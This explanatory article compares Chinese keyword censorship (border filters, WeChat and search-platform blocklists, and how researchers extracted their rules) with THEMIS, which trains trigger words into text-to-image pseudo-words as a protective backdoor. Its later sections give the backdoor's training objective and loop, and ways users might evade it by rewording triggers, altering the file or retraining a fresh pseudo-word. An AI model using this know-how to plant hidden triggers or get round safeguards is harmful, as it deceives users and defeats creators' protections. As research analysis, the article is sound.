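# Keyword blocklists in Chinese internet censorship and trigger-word blocking in text-to-image models: how far evasion carries over

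## Two filters that act on words

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases that software uses to block any text containing one of them. Internet censorship in China has relied on blocklists since the early 2000s, both on the cables that carry traffic across the national border and inside domestic services such as the messaging app WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo. To write about a listed subject, people replace the listed characters with ones that sound the same or nearly the same (homophone substitution), or they convey the meaning through synonym, allusion or description (paraphrase).

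In 2023, researchers introduced a similar but much smaller filter for text-to-image models, AI models that produce a picture from a written prompt. They train a list of words into an add-on file that teaches an image generator one new thing, such as a particular building. When a prompt combines the new thing with a listed word, the generator draws something unrelated. Users of the file can reword their prompts too, and the long Chinese record is an obvious place to look for the likely results.

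### The Great Firewall

Mingshi Wu explains in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that the Great Firewall is an umbrella term for a series of censorship systems. Permanent government bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, work on it alongside contractors. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal files leaked from one contractor, Geedge Networks, and from a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering.

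*The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025), a study by an editor and a computer scientist for the online magazine ChinaFile, covers much of what a newcomer needs to know about China's censorship system. Its executive summary distinguishes network-level censorship, which inspects and blocks traffic at the border, from service-level censorship, which companies must carry out on their own platforms.

Five state-owned internet providers carry China's domestic traffic and run the gateways through which it leaves the country, so the government can put inspection equipment, called middleboxes, beside the cables. Batke and Edelson give an invented example in *III. Network-Level Censorship*. Someone in Guangdong tries to open a page on the site of the American broadcaster CNBC, and the page's address ends in "falungong", the name of a spiritual movement that China bans. The request leaves the user's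 computer as packets, small chunks of data. Equipment near the border sends copies of the packets to a middlebox, which compares the address with a list that includes "falun gong", "fa lun" and "flg". If there is a match, the middlebox sends each end of the connection a forged packet that appears to come from the other end and tells it to disconnect. Both computers then disconnect. The original request may well have reached CNBC by then, but the forged packet gets to the user before CNBC's reply because it has less far to travel.

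On encrypted websites, the middleboxes can read only the name of the site, not the page address. By 2019, China had added middleboxes that match listed words against that name. Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues sent thousands of test words across the border for *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?* (2021), and thought that the authorities were by then concentrating on lists that applications enforce.

It is unclear who writes the border lists. The same entries seem to be on centrally run equipment across the country, which suggests that the central government writes them. But Batke and Edelson, in *Censorship*, acknowledge that they cannot see how the lists are compiled or who passes them to whom, and some provinces or cities may run stricter filters of their own.

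### Platform blocklists

Much of what people in China write online stays within the country, where private companies police it. According to Batke and Edelson in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, a platform's software usually checks every post against a keyword list and either removes matching posts or passes them to a human reviewer. Some entries combine several keywords and block a text only if it contains all of them. A worker at a major search engine said a front-line reviewer handles more than 10,000 items a day, and companies posted more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022.

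The companies write most of these lists themselves. The government does order specific removals, as in August 2023, when it told platforms to remove nearly everything about a band called Slap, including merchandise. But it does not seem to issue a master list. Batke and Edelson suggest this is because a company with an official list could say it was not at fault for missing a word that wasn't on it. Companies can be liable for illegal content even if they did not know it was illegal, so they have reason to block borderline content too. The border and platform lists differ a great deal. When Rambert and colleagues tested words that Chinese chat applications censored, only 8% also triggered blocking by the border equipment.

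The authorities don't fully trust the companies. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, hired the same Institute of Information Engineering to build a system that posts banned material on commercial platforms to test how they respond.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that anyone can download and run at home. Suppose a user types "a photo of a building on fire".

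The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word such as "fire" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word tends to break into several. A dictionary maps each token to a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion and 1,024 in version 2.1. These numbers are learned in training, and words with related meanings tend to end up with similar vectors.

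The vectors then pass through the text encoder, a neural network that adjusts them based on one another. After this step, the vector for "fire" partly reflects the word "building" that came before it. The rest of the system receives only the encoder's output from the prompt.

The picture starts as random noise. A second network, the diffusion model, takes this noisy image and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the image is noise. The program subtracts some of the predicted noise, feeds the slightly cleaner image back in, and repeats this many times until the picture fits the prompt. The network's developers trained it to predict noise by adding known amounts of it to captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands to full size.

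At no point on this route does anything compare the prompt with a list of words. A filter that works inside the model has to work through the vectors, and for that one needs a way to tell how close two vectors are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. The arithmetic is the same for vectors with a thousand numbers.

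*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on trigger-word blocking, uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn texts and images into vectors. Scores for different kinds of pair are not comparable, and a score of 0.7 does not mean "70% alike". In the paper's tests with ordinary prompts, generated pictures scored about 0.62 to 0.85 against photographs of the same subject, but only 0.25 to 0.29 against the prompt text, even when they showed what the prompt described.

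### A building on fire

Wu and colleagues use Intempo, a building in Spain, to explain the purpose of their filter. Stable Diffusion cannot draw Intempo because its training pictures did not include the building. A creator can add it with textual inversion, which learns a new word vector from a few pictures and leaves the model unchanged. The procedure adjusts the vector over thousands of small steps until prompts that contain it produce pictures of Intempo. The learned vector is called a pseudo-word, and papers write it as S*. It sits in the model's dictionary like any other entry but belongs to no human language. A pseudo-word for Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up around 30 kilobytes, while a copy of the model retrained to draw the building takes up more than 5 gigabytes. Creators share and sell pseudo-words on sites such as Civitai, which Wu and colleagues say has 12 to 13 million monthly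 users.

Someone who has downloaded the Intempo pseudo-word can type "a painting of S*" and get a painting of the building. They can also type "a photo of a S* on fire" and get what looks like a news photograph of a fire that never happened. The creator would like to allow paintings of the building but prevent fake photographs of it burning.

Older defences do not fit this case, because the user runs the model at home and the creator never sees a prompt. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can check prompts as they arrive, but the creator cannot. Researchers have retrained models to stop them generating unwanted subjects, but the user can download a copy that was not retrained. An artist can add faint noise to pictures before publishing them so that personalisation methods fail to learn from them, but this would block the paintings as well as the fires.

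That leaves the pseudo-word, the only piece that the creator makes and the user needs. Wu and colleagues list trigger words such as "on fire" and, while training the pseudo-word, pair each trigger with an unrelated target image, such as a red teapot. A prompt that contains a trigger word should then produce the teapot, while other prompts should still produce Intempo. The technique comes from computer security, where a hidden rule of this sort is called a backdoor and is normally an attack. An earlier version of the work, *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023), uses the Eiffel Tower instead of Intempo.

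Wu and colleagues measure success mainly by the protection success rate. For prompts that contain a listed word, this is the share of images that human judges say do not show what the prompt asked for. An image can count as a success without showing the teapot. In their example, a prompt for a naked person produces five images of a teapot, two of a clothed person and one of a naked body, which counts as seven successes out of eight.

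### Five points of comparison

No published study appears to test the two filters side by side. None of the 46 works that Wu and colleagues cite is about internet censorship. Of the closest studies, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) audits Chinese political censorship in nine models that describe pictures, and *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tries 161 prompts on each of five image generators to see which they refuse. Any forecast about trigger words from the Chinese record is therefore an inference from two separate literatures, which also measure different things. Studies of Chinese lists record which words get blocked or how long a post survives, while the trigger-word work has judges look at pictures. The inference is only as good as the similarity between the filters, which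 has to hold on five points.

1. What the filter matches. A middlebox or a platform's keyword list looks for particular characters in a particular order. A trigger word takes effect through the vectors that the text encoder produces, so a word that nobody listed may still set it off if its vector lies close enough to a listed one.

2. Who or what must understand the reworded text. On a Chinese platform the software does the blocking and a person does the reading, and rewording works whenever the person grasps something that the software misses. In an image generator no such person stands at the other end. The encoder that the user needs in order to get a burning building is the same encoder through which the trigger word acts, so a phrase too obscure for the encoder also fails to produce the fire. Wu and colleagues noticed this conflict on the attacker's side and lean on it when they admit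 that they cannot prove their method stops every case. Of the five points, this one probably does most to separate the two filters.

3. What overblocking costs, and whom. Overblocking means blocking harmless text or images along with the intended ones. The border system once cut off mentorproject.com because the name contains that of a banned site, torproject.com, and researchers found by 2024 that the authorities had corrected this sort of error. A platform that blocks too much annoys the users it lives on. With a pseudo-word the loss falls on honest users, whose harmless pictures come out worse or not at all, and on the creator who wanted them to have the file.

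4. Whether anyone can revise the list. A platform can add a word at any time, and each later post then meets the longer list. The pressure to do so continues: Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities in Beijing have directed platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material. A pseudo-word on a stranger's hard drive stays as it was on the day of the download. Its creator can train a better one and publish that, but the old copies go on working.

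5. What happens to someone who tries. At the border the immediate penalty is small. For about 90 seconds after a match, Rambert and colleagues found, further requests from the same computer to the same site had a 50–75% chance of failing even if they contained no listed word. On a platform the consequences can follow a person home. Companies report some users to the authorities, chiefly those with a large audience, and ChinaFile's *I. Meatspace* describes how local police used chat logs that the state-owned provider China Telecom had stored under customers' names and ID numbers. Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, counted action against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*. That total covers violations of every kind, and it says nothing about how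 many began with a keyword match. The person who types "on fire" after S* at home gets a red teapot. Nobody else learns of it, and another attempt costs only the time it takes to draw another picture.

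## How Chinese keyword lists decide what to block

The border equipment and the platforms both use software that checks whether a listed string of characters occurs anywhere in a longer text. They check different texts, and encryption now hides most of what the border equipment used to inspect.

### Reading a request at the border

A web request without encryption is a few lines of plain text. If someone searches an invented site for 法轮 (*falun*, the Buddhist wheel of dharma and part of the name Falun Gong), their computer sends something like this:

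```
GET /search?k=法轮 HTTP/1.1
Host: echo.example
```

The part after GET is the path, which identifies the page the user wants and often includes the words they typed into a search box. The Host line names the site. Cookies and the contents of longer forms come further down.

*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) reports that a middlebox starts tracking a connection when the user's computer sends the opening packet that asks the site to connect. If the middlebox then finds a listed string in its copy of the user's request, it sends three forged reset packets, the standard signal for dropping a connection, to both the user's computer and the site's.

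The middlebox does not check whether the site has replied. An opening packet followed directly by a request was enough to trigger the resets, which let Hoang and colleagues test 1.02 billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023.

To find out which parts of a request trigger blocking, Rambert and colleagues sent requests from inside and outside mainland China with a listed word in one place at a time: the path, the Host line, a cookie, an invented header, or the body of a form. The connection broke only when the word was in the path or the Host line. They also set up servers that answered harmless requests with pages full of listed words, and found no sign that the filtering equipment checks replies.

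The equipment matches strings literally. When researchers put variations on falundafa.org, a Falun Gong site, in the Host line, the equipment broke connections for enfalundafa.org and falundafa.orgaa as well. Neither site exists, but both names contain the listed string. The equipment let falundafa.net through because that name does not contain the string.

The researchers began with 451 terms in English and simplified Chinese from a list of blocked terms that another researcher, Xia Chu, compiled in 2014. Only 78 still had a consistent effect. Fifteen of these broke the connection whatever else the request contained, including Ultrasurf (a program for getting round censorship), Radio Free Asia and the Chinese title of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The other 63 broke it only if the request also contained the English word "search". For example, a request for /search?k=法轮 failed, but one for /update?k=法轮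 went through.

Rambert and colleagues discovered the "search" condition by accident. They then tried the 10,000 most common English words and three Chinese words related to searching, but none had the same effect. The connection still broke when 32,768 letters of padding separated "search" from the listed word. The researchers suggest that the authorities reserve outright bans for especially sensitive material and try to discourage people from searching for the rest.

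The equipment missed up to 25% of the requests it should have blocked, and it blocked nothing on the route from a computer in Pittsburgh to one in Shanghai. It also broke 1–3% of harmless connections. Batke and Edelson put the share of sensitive traffic that gets through at 3–25% across several studies, and mention that heavy traffic can overwhelm the system. A government that mainly wants to discourage people may accept these errors.

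### What encryption hides

A middlebox can only match words it can read. With HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, it can usually read only the site's name, which the user's computer sends while setting up the encryption. GreatFire's *Censorship of HTTPS in China*, an undated page from a group that monitors Chinese blocking, points out that users of the encrypted versions of Google and Wikipedia could look up thousands of terms that the firewall otherwise blocked. The firewall can still block a whole site, and by 2021 it was blocking the Chinese Wikipedia.

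The Great Firewall does not seem to apply its keyword list to the site name, which stays readable in an HTTPS connection. Rambert and colleagues gave their own test site addresses containing "ultrasurf" and 多维 (the name of a Chinese news site). Both keywords break unencrypted connections, but neither broke an HTTPS connection. The researchers suspect that the firewall uses a separate list for encrypted traffic, containing only the names of banned sites.

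Hoang and colleagues detected 943,000 domains blocked by the filter for unencrypted requests and 55,000 blocked by the HTTPS filter. The filter for unencrypted requests still matters because few people type "https://" before an address, and if they don't, the browser's first request may go out unencrypted. Because both filters block whole sites, they cannot block a single newspaper article without blocking the entire newspaper.

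*GFW Technical Review 06*, a 2026 post on a technical blog, concludes that keyword matching on unencrypted requests at the border has "largely lost" its effectiveness because the vast majority of web traffic now uses HTTPS. But *A Wall Behind A Wall* (2025), a study of regional censorship in China, still lists matching on the Host line as one of the firewall's ways of blocking sites.

Forged resets have also stayed in use longer than the word lists. GFW Report's *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (2025) documents a night when the equipment sent them to connections on port 443, the numbered channel that HTTPS normally uses, regardless of which site the user wanted and without using a word list. Other common ports were unaffected, and by 1:48 a.m. the researchers could no longer trigger the block.

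### Lists on phones and on servers

Encryption does not stop a platform from reading its users' text, because they send the text to the platform itself. It may protect a WeChat message on its way to the servers of Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, but the software there can read it. *Missing Links* (2023), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, explains how search engines in China can censor selectively where HTTPS prevents the national firewall from doing so. The firewall has to block a site completely or not at all, while a search engine can hide the site's pages for some queries and show them for others.

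According to Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a platform can keep its keyword list in the app on the user's phone or on a server. If the list is in the app, the app checks each message before sending it. Researchers can take the app apart and copy the entire list, as they did with TOM-Skype, the version of Skype sold in China until 2013. WeChat keeps its list on a server, so outsiders can only send test messages and see which ones arrive.

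In the summer of 2016, Citizen Lab sent 26,821 terms from other apps' blocklists through WeChat. In one-to-one chats, WeChat blocked only the name Falun Gong, in both simplified and traditional characters. In group chats, which reach more people, it blocked 174 entries. WeChat told neither the sender nor the recipients that it had blocked anything. The filter applied to any account registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, even if the user had moved abroad. The full list was probably longer than 174 entries, since the test could detect only terms that Citizen Lab sent.

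The companies have strong reasons to keep such lists. The Cyberspace Administration's 2020 rules forbid platforms from transmitting "illegal" information, which includes content that harms the nation's honour. Authorities can fine a company or suspend its service, and ChinaFile reports that the head of a video-streaming platform received a 42-month prison sentence because too much pornography circulated on it.

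Some lists contain tens of thousands of entries, so writing one from scratch is a lot of work. Citizen Lab found that companies often use whatever list is easiest to get, and that software developers have taken lists with them when they changed jobs. Even so, two companies' lists overlap little on average.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an entry came from the government or the company. Between January and May 2020, WeChat blocked more than 2,000 keywords about the coronavirus pandemic, according to a summary of Citizen Lab's findings by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* (2020) reported that it was unclear whether WeChat was following orders. The researchers thought it might have been blocking too much to avoid a reprimand.

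Rambert and colleagues started with Citizen Lab's collection of terms from Chinese chat applications, which had about 63,200 entries after they removed duplicates and web addresses. With help from native speakers, they picked 16,475 terms that seemed likely to be sensitive and sent those across the border. The 8% overlap between the chat lists and the border list is a share of these 16,475 terms, so the share for the whole collection is probably lower.

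Most of the overlap also depends on the "search" condition. Of the 15,459 selected terms that were not in traditional characters, about 1,220 broke the connection when "search" was present, but only about 65 (0.4%) did without it.

Just 68 short strings accounted for all of the hits among those 1,220 terms. One string, 六四 ("June Fourth", the date of the Tiananmen massacre in 1989), accounted for more than half. A chat company may list dozens of phrases about the massacre, but the border equipment catches them all by matching those two characters.

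### Working out a rule from outside

Rambert and colleagues found those 68 strings with a method that researchers had developed for WeChat. Citizen Lab used a version of the method on eight search platforms in 2023. By then, Citizen Lab's database had grown to 505,903 different terms from thousands of lists. It joined the terms into one text and entered that text on each platform in pieces as long as the search box allowed, about 20 Chinese characters on Weibo.

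When a platform blocked a piece of text, the program cut off the second half and tested what remained. If that was still blocked, the program cut more, and if not, it put some back. Repeating this found the last character of a listed keyword, and a similar search found the first. The program then tested the keyword alone. If the platform let it through, the rule had to have another part, and the program looked for it in the remaining text.

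This produced 60,774 different rules across the platforms. Citizen Lab left out Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, because it kept banning the testers.

Some platforms return an empty page for a blocked query, which looks the same as the page for a query with no results. Citizen Lab told the two apart by using queries that should return results. On Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site, it searched for posts that contained "the" but not Xi Jinping's name, which it excluded with a minus sign. Many posts must match, but the site returned none. The filter blocked the query because the name appeared in it, even though the search engine treats the minus sign as an exclusion.

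### Keyword combinations

Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a filter cannot easily compare whole words and looks for a run of characters instead. One of the phrases that WeChat blocked in 2016 was 六四纪念馆, "June 4 memorial". Citizen Lab's results fit a rule like this one, although nobody outside the company has seen the real code:

```
text = remove_spaces_and_punctuation(message)
if "六四纪念馆" in text:
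    block(message)
```

A message containing that phrase did not arrive. The message "今天是六四, 我要去纪念馆" ("Today is June fourth, I will go to the memorial") did arrive, because 我要去 still separates 六四 from 纪念馆 after the comma is removed.

Other entries were keyword combinations, which trigger blocking only when all their parts are present. One combined 六四 (June Fourth), 学生 (student) and 民主运动 (democracy movement).

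```
parts = ["六四", "学生", "民主运动"]
if every part in parts is in text:
    block(message)
```

WeChat delivered each of the three parts when Citizen Lab sent it alone. It then blocked a message in Chinese whose writer said that their birthday was June 4, that they were a student and that they were reading a book about democracy movements. The parts were in separate sentences unrelated to the massacre, but the rule only requires all three to appear somewhere in the message.

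On WeChat, the parts of a rule can appear in any order and may overlap. In Citizen Lab's example, a rule with the parts "Xi", "Jinping" and "gif" would block "gif of Xi Jinping" and the misspelt "Xi Jinpingif", but not "Xi gif". Other platforms can be stricter about order or more sensitive to context. The shopping site Jingdong blocked 枪 (gun) but not 网枪 (net gun), which contains the same character.

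Of the 174 entries that Citizen Lab found in 2016, 79 were combinations, which block a message only if it contains every word listed. Combinations appeal to censors mainly because they are more precise. A rule on 六四 alone would block any mention of the fourth of June. Suppose each of three words appears in one message in 100, independently of the others. A rule on one word then blocks 10,000 messages in a million, while a rule that needs all three blocks one. Words on the same subject tend to appear together, so the real difference is smaller, but still large enough to matter to an app with hundreds of millions of daily users.

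Keyword combinations also let censors target a subject whose words are harmless on their own. A content reviewer quoted by Batke and Edelson said that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive only when "Xinjiang" appears with it. Quartz reported that on WeChat, the Chinese phrases for "China human rights" and "criticize Chinese government" each went through alone, but a message with both did not.

Some rules are narrower still. In August 2016, during protests in the city of Lianyungang over a possible nuclear plant, WeChat blocked the combination of "city-wide strike", "15 day carry out" and two place names. It had lifted the block by November.

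This precision suits the companies, which lose users if they delete too much. Batke and Edelson cite Blake Miller, who studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo and concluded that platforms sometimes disobey government directives when obeying would hurt their business.

A censor who uses narrow rules has to write more of them. In 2023 Baidu had 559 rules that contained 习, Xi Jinping's surname, many of them for particular puns and insults. When a query matched one of these rules, Baidu showed only results from approved sites. Microsoft's Bing did the same with a single rule that applied to every query containing 习. Citizen Lab found that Bing's one rule affected more queries about Xi than Baidu's 559.

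Narrow rules are also easier to evade. A rule triggers a block only when all its parts are present, so a user who works out the rule needs to reword only one part. Working out the rule is harder when the platform doesn't notify the user of the block.

A trigger word resembles a two-part keyword combination, since "on fire" produces the teapot only if the prompt also contains the pseudo-word S*. Someone who wants a picture of Intempo burning has to include S*, so they can reword only the trigger.

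### Classifiers and chatbots

A platform could also train a machine-learning system to recognise forbidden text without a keyword list. As of 2023, Citizen Lab had not seen one used for real-time political censorship. It suggested that such a system would need to make few mistakes and keep up with daily changes in what is politically sensitive.

Pornography changes more slowly, and Citizen Lab seems to have encountered a classifier for it by accident. Citizen Lab's program reported four rules under which Bing returned no results, but they were nearly meaningless strings, such as "you" three times followed by an obscenity. The program had probably been trying to extract a keyword list from a system that did not have one. Trigger-word blocking has features of both keyword lists and classifiers, because a person writes the list but a trained component does the matching.

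According to Batke and Edelson, companies were adding machine learning to their automated censorship by 2025 but still used keyword lists. The reviewer they quote said keyword filtering removes a lot of material before any human sees it.

The lists have also spread to AI chatbots. Separate software checks both the user's messages and the chatbot's answers for sensitive words, and ends the conversation if it finds one. The software company Qihoo 360 uses such a check, with human reviewers who read chats and update the blocklist.

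This check runs on servers in China, so the same model gives less censored answers when someone runs it on a server abroad. Some censorship remains because developers also limit what a model learns in training or train it to give approved answers. Those effects stay with the model wherever it runs, as a trigger word stays with its pseudo-word.

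## How a trigger word is trained into a personalised concept

Wu and colleagues' method, THEMIS, leaves the image generator unchanged and alters only how a creator trains a pseudo-word, so it helps to know how that training works without blocking.

### Learning the pseudo-word

The creator starts with a few pictures of the subject (five, in Wu and colleagues' experiments). At each step the program picks a picture, adds a random amount of noise, and gives the result to the diffusion model along with a caption such as "a photo of S*". The model predicts the noise, poorly at first because the vector for S* carries no information about Intempo yet. The program then works out which small change to the vector would have improved the prediction, and makes that change.

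As a formula, textual inversion looks for

```
v* = argmin_v  E ‖ ε − ε_Θ( z_t , t , c_θ(y(v)) ) ‖²
```

The program adjusts the vector v, and y(v) is the caption with v in place of S*. The text encoder, c_θ, turns this into the encoded caption, c_θ(y(v)). The noisy picture is z_t, where a higher t means more noise. The diffusion model, ε_Θ, takes the noisy picture, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise. The noise the program added is ε.

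The double bars and the small 2 stand for the squared error. If the noise were only two numbers, (0.5, −0.2), and the model guessed (0.4, 0.1), the error would be 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. E means the average over all the pictures, captions and noise levels, and "argmin_v" means the v that makes this average smallest. The subscripts θ and Θ stand for the weights of the two networks, which stay frozen while v changes.

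### Adding the triggers

A pseudo-word that a creator trains this way combines with any word the model knows, including "fire". To stop that, Wu and colleagues add training examples of another kind. The picture is now the target image, such as the red teapot, and the caption has a trigger word in it, as in "a photo of burn S*". The formula gets a second term:

```
v* = argmin_v  E ‖ ε − ε_Θ( z_t , t , c_θ(y(v)) ) ‖²
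        + λ Σ_i E ‖ ε − ε_Θ( z_t(i) , t , c_θ(y(v) ⊕ tr_i) ) ‖²
```

Here tr_i is the i-th trigger word on the creator's list, ⊕ means adding it to the caption, and z_t(i) is a noisy version of the target image for that trigger. Σ_i sums the errors over the list, and λ sets how much the triggers count relative to the subject.

One vector can serve both purposes because the text encoder adjusts each word's vector according to the words around it. S* is therefore encoded differently in "a photo of S*" than in "a photo of burn S*". Training searches for a v that the encoder turns into something like Intempo in the first caption and something like a teapot in the second.

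Computing the sum over the list is slow because the program has to run the diffusion model for every trigger at every step. With ten triggers, training took nearly 5.5 times as long as ordinary textual inversion. Wu and colleagues tried two shortcuts. Using a random selection of the triggers at each step worked better for Stable Diffusion. For Latent Diffusion, an earlier research model that Stable Diffusion was based on, they preferred to mix the two kinds of example at random.

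### The training loop

That mixing procedure is the paper's main algorithm. With the settings that Wu and colleagues used, it runs roughly like this:

```
v = starting vector
repeat 10,000 times:
    loss = 0
    repeat 10 times:
        if random_number(0, 1) < beta:
            picture = a picture of the subject
            caption = scramble("a photo of S*", gamma)
        else:
            i = random entry on the trigger list
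            picture = target image for trigger i
            caption = "a photo of" + trigger i + "S*"
        add noise to picture
        loss = loss + squared error of the model's noise prediction
    v = v − 0.005 × (gradient of loss with respect to v)
```

The gradient in the last line is the direction of change in v that would raise the error fastest, so the program moves v in the opposite direction.

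Beta is the probability that a training example is an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.5. Over 10,000 steps of ten examples each, that gives about 50,000 examples of the subject and 50,000 with a trigger word. The algorithm uses beta in place of λ, and on average it minimises the formula above with λ = (1 − beta) / (beta × N), where N is the number of triggers. At a beta of 0.5, λ is 1 for a single trigger and 0.1 for ten. Each added trigger therefore leaves less training for the others, which is one of several reasons to keep the list short.

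When Wu and colleagues varied beta with a single trigger, higher values made the pictures look more like the real subject and weakened the block. Beta affected the likeness much more than it affected the block. They conclude that a trigger is easy to train into a pseudo-word.

Gamma controls how often the program drops or swaps words in the ordinary captions. The set of captions is small, so without some variety the vector would fit those few sentences too closely. But if the caption keeps changing while the picture is always Intempo, the vector learns to override the rest of the prompt. At high values of gamma, the pictures looked more like the subject but matched the user's instructions less closely. Wu and colleagues chose 0.1 for Latent Diffusion and 0.5 for Stable Diffusion.

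The program scrambles only the ordinary captions. When the researchers used a wider range of captions for the trigger examples, arbitrary words began to set off the block. If the teapot appears under too many different captions, the model learns to associate it with S* itself instead of with "burn".

A creator who wants to block fire will probably list "burning", "fiery" and "flames" as well. Wu and colleagues group the words into clusters by the distance between their vectors and give each cluster its own target image, so that similar words pull the pseudo-word in the same direction. In one test they blocked three clusters at once, built around burning, rebellion and catastrophe, and reached protection success rates of 96%, 94% and 100%. Sharing one image among all the triggers would greatly reduce how well the pseudo-word responds to ordinary prompts because, as *Backdooring Textual Inversion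 for Concept Censorship* notes, the target images compete with the subject during training.

### What the creator and the user can do

Wu and colleagues assume that the creator knows which version of the model people will use. This is realistic because a pseudo-word for one version has the wrong number of values for another, and sharing sites list the model each file needs. After release, the creator can no longer intervene, and the user can switch off any safety filter.

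The user can also tamper with the model and the file, and Wu and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

- A creator can build a pseudo-word from two or three vectors instead of one, and a user can then delete some of them. Protection stayed at 91–99%, and the pictures lost much of their likeness to the subject.
- Adding random noise to the pseudo-word lowered protection to about 93% at worst. More noise than that ruined the subject as well.
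- Retraining Stable Diffusion on explicit pictures, to make it better at drawing them, left protection at 96%. With an ordinary pseudo-word on the same retrained model, the rate was 1%.
- On Openjourney, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its makers retrained to imitate the image service Midjourney, the rate was 98%, against 3% for an ordinary pseudo-word.

The trigger survives changes to the model because it works through the text encoder, which this sort of retraining barely touches.

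Wu and colleagues' other main assumption is harder to accept. They assume that the user lacks the pictures or skill to train a pseudo-word for the same subject, since otherwise the user would not need to download one. But they collected their own pictures from the internet, and needed only five of each subject and two consumer graphics cards. Anyone who can find five photographs of Intempo can train an unprotected pseudo-word for it. The assumption makes more sense for a private person's portrait or an unreleased product.

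Even then, a user could generate a set of harmless pictures with the protected pseudo-word and train a new one on them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) admit in *LoRAShield* that this would get around their own, similar defence. Wu and colleagues tested a milder attack, in which the user continues to train the protected pseudo-word on its own harmless output, and the block survived. They suggest that training hardly changed the pseudo-word because the pictures already fitted it so well. Training a new pseudo-word from scratch would probably work better for the user, because it would start without the trigger and its training pictures would contain no teapots.

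### Results in four scenarios

Wu and colleagues took four kinds of misuse from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. Their prompts included "a photo of S* on fire", "a naked S*", "S* in prison" and "a photo of S* vomiting". They ran each scenario on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, with both an ordinary pseudo-word and a protected one.

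The protection success rate includes images that miss the prompt for reasons unrelated to the triggers. Image generators often leave out part of a prompt, so even an ordinary pseudo-word with no triggers scored from 2% to 47%. The last two columns of the table correct for this by comparing unwanted images, which are those that show what the prompt asked for.

| Scenario | Model | Success rate, ordinary pseudo-word | Success rate, protected pseudo-word | Unwanted images, before and after | Relative cut |
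|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Latent Diffusion | 3% | 99% | 97% → 1% | 99% |
| Deception | Stable Diffusion | 25% | 98% | 75% → 2% | 97% |
| Sexual material | Latent Diffusion | 8% | 100% | 92% → 0% | 100% |
| Sexual material | Stable Diffusion | 47% | 97% | 53% → 3% | 94% |
| Illegal activity | Latent Diffusion | 23% | 100% | 77% → 0% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | Stable Diffusion | 33% | 95% | 67% → 5% | 93% |
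| Shocking content | Latent Diffusion | 2% | 100% | 98% → 0% | 100% |
| Shocking content | Stable Diffusion | 14% | 100% | 86% → 0% | 100% |

For sexual material on Stable Diffusion, the triggers reduced the unwanted images from 53 in 100 to 3, a drop of about 94%. The success rate is higher, at 97%, because it includes the 47 images in 100 that would have failed even without the triggers. That baseline may be high partly because Stable Diffusion 2.1 is already a censored model. *Buster* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of a model whose makers filtered the training data.

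The correction does not change the overall results much. The cuts range from 93% to 100%, and in three of the four scenarios they are a little lower on Stable Diffusion, the model that people use in practice.

The automatic scores agree with the human ones. In the deception scenario on Stable Diffusion, when prompts contained a trigger word, images made with an ordinary pseudo-word scored 0.93 for similarity to the real subject, while those made with a protected one scored 0.54. Similarity to the target image was 0.56 with the ordinary pseudo-word and 0.71 with the protected one. When prompts had no trigger word, similarity to the subject was 0.81 for both pseudo-words.

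The 2023 version of the paper reports the same eight success rates as the table's Latent Diffusion rows, and several identical similarity scores, but labels them as results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also describes the pseudo-word as a vector of 1,280 numbers, which is too long for the first generation of Stable Diffusion. The later label, Latent Diffusion, is therefore probably correct, so only the table's Stable Diffusion rows are evidence about Stable Diffusion.

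### The judges

One hundred people aged 21 to 30, 69 of them men, looked at the images and answered questions such as whether an image represented "a photo of * on fire". The researchers did not tell them that the study was about blocking, and mixed in some harmless images to disguise its purpose.

To measure agreement among the judges, Wu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

```
kappa = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)
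```

P is how often two judges gave the same answer about an image, and Pe is how often they would have done so by chance. A kappa of 1 means that the judges always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than they would by chance. For sexual material on Stable Diffusion with the protected pseudo-word, two judges agreed about 97.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.57. It was that low because 97% of all answers were "no", so two judges would have agreed by chance 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of the time.

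Most of the disagreement in that case was over six images, which many judges thought did show what the prompt asked for. So the remaining 3% is probably a few borderline pictures that divided the judges. Wu and colleagues treat such division as a good sign because it means many people found even the worst images harmless, though that might not reassure someone whose likeness appears in one of them.

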